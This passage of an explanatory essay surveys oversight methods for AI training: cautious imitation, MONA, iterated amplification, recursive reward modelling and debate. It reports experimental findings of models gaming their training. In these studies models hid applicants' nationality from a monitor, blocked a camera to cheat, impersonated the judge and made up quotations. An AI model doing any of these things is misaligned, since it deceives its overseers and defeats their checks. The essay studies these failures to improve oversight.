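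### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference policy to the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which defers to the teacher when it is uncertain. This imitator keeps every model of the teacher that is still reasonably plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it.

Suppose two models of the email teacher remain. One gives a 0.7 probability that she accepts a certain invitation and 0.3 that she declines, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The cautious imitator accepts with probability 0.5, declines with probability 0.3 and asks her with the remaining 0.2. If either model assigns zero probability to her disclosing medical records, the imitator won't disclose them.

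Call the cautious imitator ν and the teacher's true policy μ. As long as μ is among the plausible models, ν never gives an action a higher probability than μ does, so

D(π‖ν) ≥ D(π‖μ).

Any learner within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the teacher, which the ordinary method does not ensure. Designers can make it as likely as they want that μ stays among the plausible models, but keeping more models means more requests for help. The requests still become rare, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

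Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions may be a start. But they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Even a perfect version of this limit would stop being useful on tasks the teacher could not do. She may be able to recognise a cure for malaria, but if she would never take the steps that lead to it, the learner can't take them either. People can often recognise a goal without knowing how to reach it. A passenger, for example, knows when she has arrived safely even if she could not have driven the route. This counts against the objection that rewards also have to be extrapolated to new situations, and that a system that can do that can probably extrapolate normal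 behaviour too.

A learner can still be far more reliable than its teacher under this limit. If the teacher gets each of 20 independent decisions right 60% of the time, she gets all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts. A learner that gets them all right every time departs from her by 20 × ln(1/0.6), or about 10.2 nats. But a single step that she would never take makes the departure infinite. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim only for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

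### Approval instead of outcomes

Developers can also let the learner take unfamiliar steps, as long as an overseer approves each one based on what she expects it to achieve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

Suppose the email assistant writes the questionnaire that clients later use to rate its work. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the questionnaire for the ratings that follow, so the assistant would learn to ask flattering questions. With MONA, the questionnaire earns only what the teacher thinks of it in advance. In state s, the learner chooses the action a that maximises

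r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. She makes that estimate without seeing what happens next. The learner gains nothing now from setting up a trick that pays off later, so training gives it no incentive to do so, even if nobody would have noticed the trick. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the same team, points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works much like this when people rate a chatbot's replies one at a time.

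Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid.

| Task | Possible trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests | Passes its own tests but does badly on better ones | Does worse on its own tests but better on the better ones |
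| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Scores higher than is possible without knowing the nationality | Scores about as high as is possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the two language tasks, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step influenced training on the first.

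In the artificial loan applications, cash flow matched the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. The ordinary learner could use nationality without naming it, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then basing its decision on the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalising them, and the learner still hid the information. The follow-up post suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. If so, a model can learn to hide its reasoning even if nobody penalises it for being open.

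The overseer's approval has to be a prediction. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the summary. The learner soon found wording that influenced the frozen copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned. A good enough prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might foresee that a trick would earn a high reward and not object to it.

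A fourth setting, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What approval costs

A learner trained with MONA can still beat an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn after it. The learner can always choose the expert's action, and it chooses a different one only if that looks better. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner therefore does at least as well as the expert from every state. They describe this as one step of improvement on the expert, whereas imitation offers none.

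The overseer's foresight limits how far the learner can go beyond the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to get with MONA, because experts did not see its value in advance. Missing such moves has no benefit in Go, where winning is what the designers want. In the loan task, MONA's lower score was an advantage because the extra points it missed came from using nationality.

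Designers can choose an intermediate setting by letting the learner optimise a few steps ahead. In the grid, longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The learner can still write a program that passes its tests by listing the expected answers, or flatter the overseer into approving a bad action. So each step has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. For a very capable system, the steps might have to be very small.

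Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. Their view is less reassuring now that, in 2026, OpenAI models exchanged messages for more than two months before anyone noticed, although they did not cause a catastrophe.

Experiments have mostly used approval either built into the task or calculated from a known good policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked what happens in the grid if the approval has to be learned. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of that task, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With exact approval, MONA never cheated and showed the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

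Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicted the intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. The learner's reward was the difference between their predictions. The best run still showed no cheating, but the learner did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each version once. A learner that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so we can't tell from these runs whether learned approval is safe or was too weak to teach the task.

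## Building a stronger teacher

Keeping a learner close to its teacher limits the learner's ability less if the teacher is more capable. Several proposals therefore leave the final judgement with a person but give them AI helpers. A bad helper could mislead the person, so developers start with weak helpers whose work the person can check, then use those helpers to train stronger ones.

### Iterated amplification

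Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced the best-known version, iterated amplification. A person, H, works in a team with several copies of the current model, X. The training cycle has four steps:

1. H takes a question that X can't answer alone, splits it into subquestions and gives each to a copy of X.
2. H combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
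3. Developers train X to give the team's answer directly.
4. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

Suppose we want to know how much Danish shops would lose if a power cut spoiled all their pineapples. H can ask three subquestions at a time, and the first model knows only simple facts. The question depends on five such facts, so H and the model can't answer it yet.

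In the first round, the team practises on an easier question from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018): how many pineapples are there in Denmark? H asks how many people live there (6 million), how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year (say, one) and how long shops and warehouses store them (two weeks). Multiplying 6 million by 2/52 gives about 230,000. Developers then train the model on many such answers until it can make these estimates in one step.

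In the second round, H asks the new model how many pineapples there are in Denmark, what share of them is in shops (half) and what one costs (20 kroner). The loss comes to 2.3 million kroner. H asks only three subquestions, but the answer to the first already draws on three facts. After k rounds, an answer can draw on up to 3^k simple facts, or 59,049 after ten rounds.

The trained model doesn't have to retrace these steps and may find shortcuts. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, except that the model learns to imitate itself plus a person instead of itself plus search. AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each game, but amplification has no such outside score. The only standard for a good answer is the way H chooses subquestions and combines the results. A second model can learn to imitate those choices, so H doesn't have to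 take part in every answer.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program that could split up the questions stood in for H. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The cycle can therefore be stable without an outside score, at least on tasks chosen because they split neatly. The experiment did not test whether people can split up real problems this way.

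### Copying the team or seeking its approval

Step 3 again involves a choice between copying and optimising. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the copying version imitative amplification. If the model could copy perfectly and training went on forever, it would match what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is an enormous tree of people in which each person can consult others, who can consult others in turn. Hubinger hopes such a system would be safe because all its planning would come from people whom developers can choose and tell how to work. It would be less useful if some problems require a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

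In the approval version, the model proposes an answer and the team scores it. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward of this kind. A model that copies the team will answer 230,000 pineapples, repeating the team's rough rounding. If the model is trained for approval instead, it might find a better estimate in customs records, provided the team can recognise it as better. If the team can't check the records, the model might just as easily invent them.

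Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, gives an example of what approval can miss. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, is much harder. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would not add such extras, but a system that tries many programs and keeps those that pass the check might.

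The team gets stronger every round, and eventually the model can't copy it. This is the block-stacking problem from Arbital again. The team could simplify its answers to make them easier to copy, but then the model learns less than the team knows. A model trained on the team's approval can instead use methods that suit it. So amplification lets a model imitate a team instead of one person, but the reason for wanting to go beyond imitation remains.

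### Whether good behaviour survives repeated copying

Yudkowsky finds the copying version more interesting, because an exact imitation of a good person would be exactly as good. But he argues that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose play scholars couldn't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that beat him. An AI system that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be superhuman, and developers would need some other way to make it safe. Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the objections, agrees completely and says this is why the scheme can't rely on perfect imitation.

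With imperfect imitation, each new model is a flawed copy of a team that already contains flawed copies. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that no later round removes. The chance of at least one such fault is about 10% after 10 rounds and 63% after 100. The risk also depends heavily on the kind of fault. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with copies that behaved just like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points. Copies that merely passed for human could have any fault a human inspector can't see.

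Christiano wants errors to make the system less competent without giving it a harmful goal. The team would therefore inspect each new model with some access to its internal workings, and developers would look for situations in which it might behave badly. Christiano considers both hard, and would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned out to be impossible. The inspection needs something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Hubinger adds that inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, since a model that is already deceptive may hide it.

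Yudkowsky also doubts that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows only English follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies without understanding them. Yudkowsky points out that this person couldn't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, thousands of good people who each handle one small piece of a problem may be unable to tell what the whole system is doing. Christiano replies that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't perform these kinds of optimisation and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He concedes that a team of good agents could still carry out a harmful search.

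The underlying disagreement is about how finely people can divide up thinking. Yudkowsky imagines workers who arrive knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work when the day ends. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a program that contained the understanding they lacked. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and testing them. That is the right way to settle the disagreement, but tasks that split neatly, like the five in the original paper, can't settle it.

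### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, avoids copying. Developers train a reward model on a person's ratings and use it to train a first agent. That agent helps the person rate the work of a second, more capable agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and the person can rate the helpers directly.

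This is also a form of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of imitation. It relies on many tasks being easier to evaluate than to do. The person's evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the writing agent isn't rewarded for being original. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next.

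Besides the imitation ceiling, they gave three reasons to expect imitation to lose out in the long run:

- Only experts can demonstrate a difficult task, while people who can't do it may still be able to rate it.
- Insight and planning leave few traces in what a person visibly does, so a learner may not pick them up.
- A learned reward may carry over to new situations better than learned behaviour does.

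They still thought imitators could serve as research assistants along the way. They also thought that imitating an expert's written reasoning, as in the pineapple example, might produce a system that is easier to understand and trust, though perhaps less competitive.

Language models have since weakened the first two reasons on that list, because the internet turned out to contain a huge number of demonstrations, including a lot of written reasoning. But a model that learns only by imitation is still limited by the skill of the people it imitates.

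### Debate

An AI system that summarises a novel might leave out its worst chapter. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method that gives a second system a reason to point out the omission. The two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one system gains the other loses. Developers train both systems on the judge's decisions, and afterwards users can take the answer without holding a debate.

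In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to the point where she can decide. If both debaters are strong, the fact that Alice didn't refute Bob's line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

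The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests why a weak judge might be enough. Replace the judge with a fast program H, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Each extra turn of argument lets the same judge settle harder questions:

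| What the AI systems do | What has to be true for "yes" to win | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Alice offers evidence x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Bob replies with y | For some x, every y leaves H(q, x, y) true | Σ₂P |
| They alternate for many turns | Alice has a good reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Every such problem can be restated in the form shown in the last row. Alice chooses the values for "some" and Bob chooses the values for "every", so Alice can win whatever Bob says if the statement is true, and otherwise Bob can always win.

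Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice claims 78,500. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many are below 500,000. If she truthfully says 41,538, she has committed herself to 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob picks that half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a closely related class of problems, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript, and the size of that part grows with the logarithm of the length of the question.

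These results assume that the judge makes no mistake on the final step and that the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and treat the claim about lying as a hypothesis to test.

#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can count the primes in each half. In other debates, he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where. Suppose she claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime. But if it is the product of two large primes, no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. When the judge asks which half contains a factor, Bob can only guess. He could explain his test instead, but for other questions he may have no such alternative.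 Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side has the advantage even when its computation is limited. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only gives a probability for each part, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. Bob can then say that each half probably contains no factor, or that he is evenly divided between them, without having to find the factor. The guarantee holds only if small errors in his probabilities don't change the final answer. This rules out long arguments in which everything depends on one weak step, including some true ones.

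### How much help the judge gets

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two debaters argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But debaters can't lie about a pixel the way they can when they argue in words.

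Researchers usually compare debates in words with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier results, in which debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage being debated, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit evidently came from debaters quoting the passage. In one experiment where only the debaters could read the passage, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

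Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points out of 100 higher with the critic than under consultancy, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, this explanation is a plausible hypothesis at best. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough, at least when nobody is training the debaters.

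A weak judge may also find advisers easier to follow when they cooperate than when they argue. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

#### The gap between judge and system

In 2025, Engels, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. The study treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A player 400 points stronger than an opponent should score about 91% against them. With a gap of that size, the estimated chances of successful oversight were:

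| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of success were lower still for stronger systems. The estimates assume that overseers can work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, as in this section's proposals. Debate did by far the best, but it still failed almost half the time, which is too often to rely on.

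#### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The experimenters arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. Some AI models judged the same debates.

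| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people more than consultancy did. But individual judges ended up only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and they started below it, which left more room to improve. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed their answers in groups, a minority that was right gave in more often than a minority that was wrong, which counts against the claim that truth has the advantage. In more varied groups, the wrong minority gave in more often.

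*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that a debater's style also affects people's verdicts. In debates about detective stories, a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Simpler kinds of help can also backfire. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent flaws. People most need help on the cases that are hard for AI, where its advice is least reliable. In the fact-checking project that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes, human raters handled the cases on which the AI was less confident, and they judged those cases significantly better than the AI did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives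 two examples in which three unaided raters all answered correctly and three raters with AI assistance all answered wrongly. In one of them, the assisted raters saw arguments for both answers but chose the wrong one, and they were less confident than the unaided raters. The examples do not show how often this happens.

#### Training against a critic

Debate is a training method, so the most relevant experiments use the judge's verdicts as a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model learned both to solve problems, as Alice, and to criticise the solutions, as Bob. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was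 the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

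When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, debate training taught her to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This is a mild test, since following a prompt is very different from having a harmful goal.

In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which solved the problem but also kept him from explaining subtle errors. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge further, Bob began bluffing and made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, although both debaters were by then writing in capitals.

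The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He learned to recognise correct solutions well enough when that was his only job, but he was slow to learn to persuade the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help, but a person comparing two infrastructure bills would have much less to check a critic's claims against.
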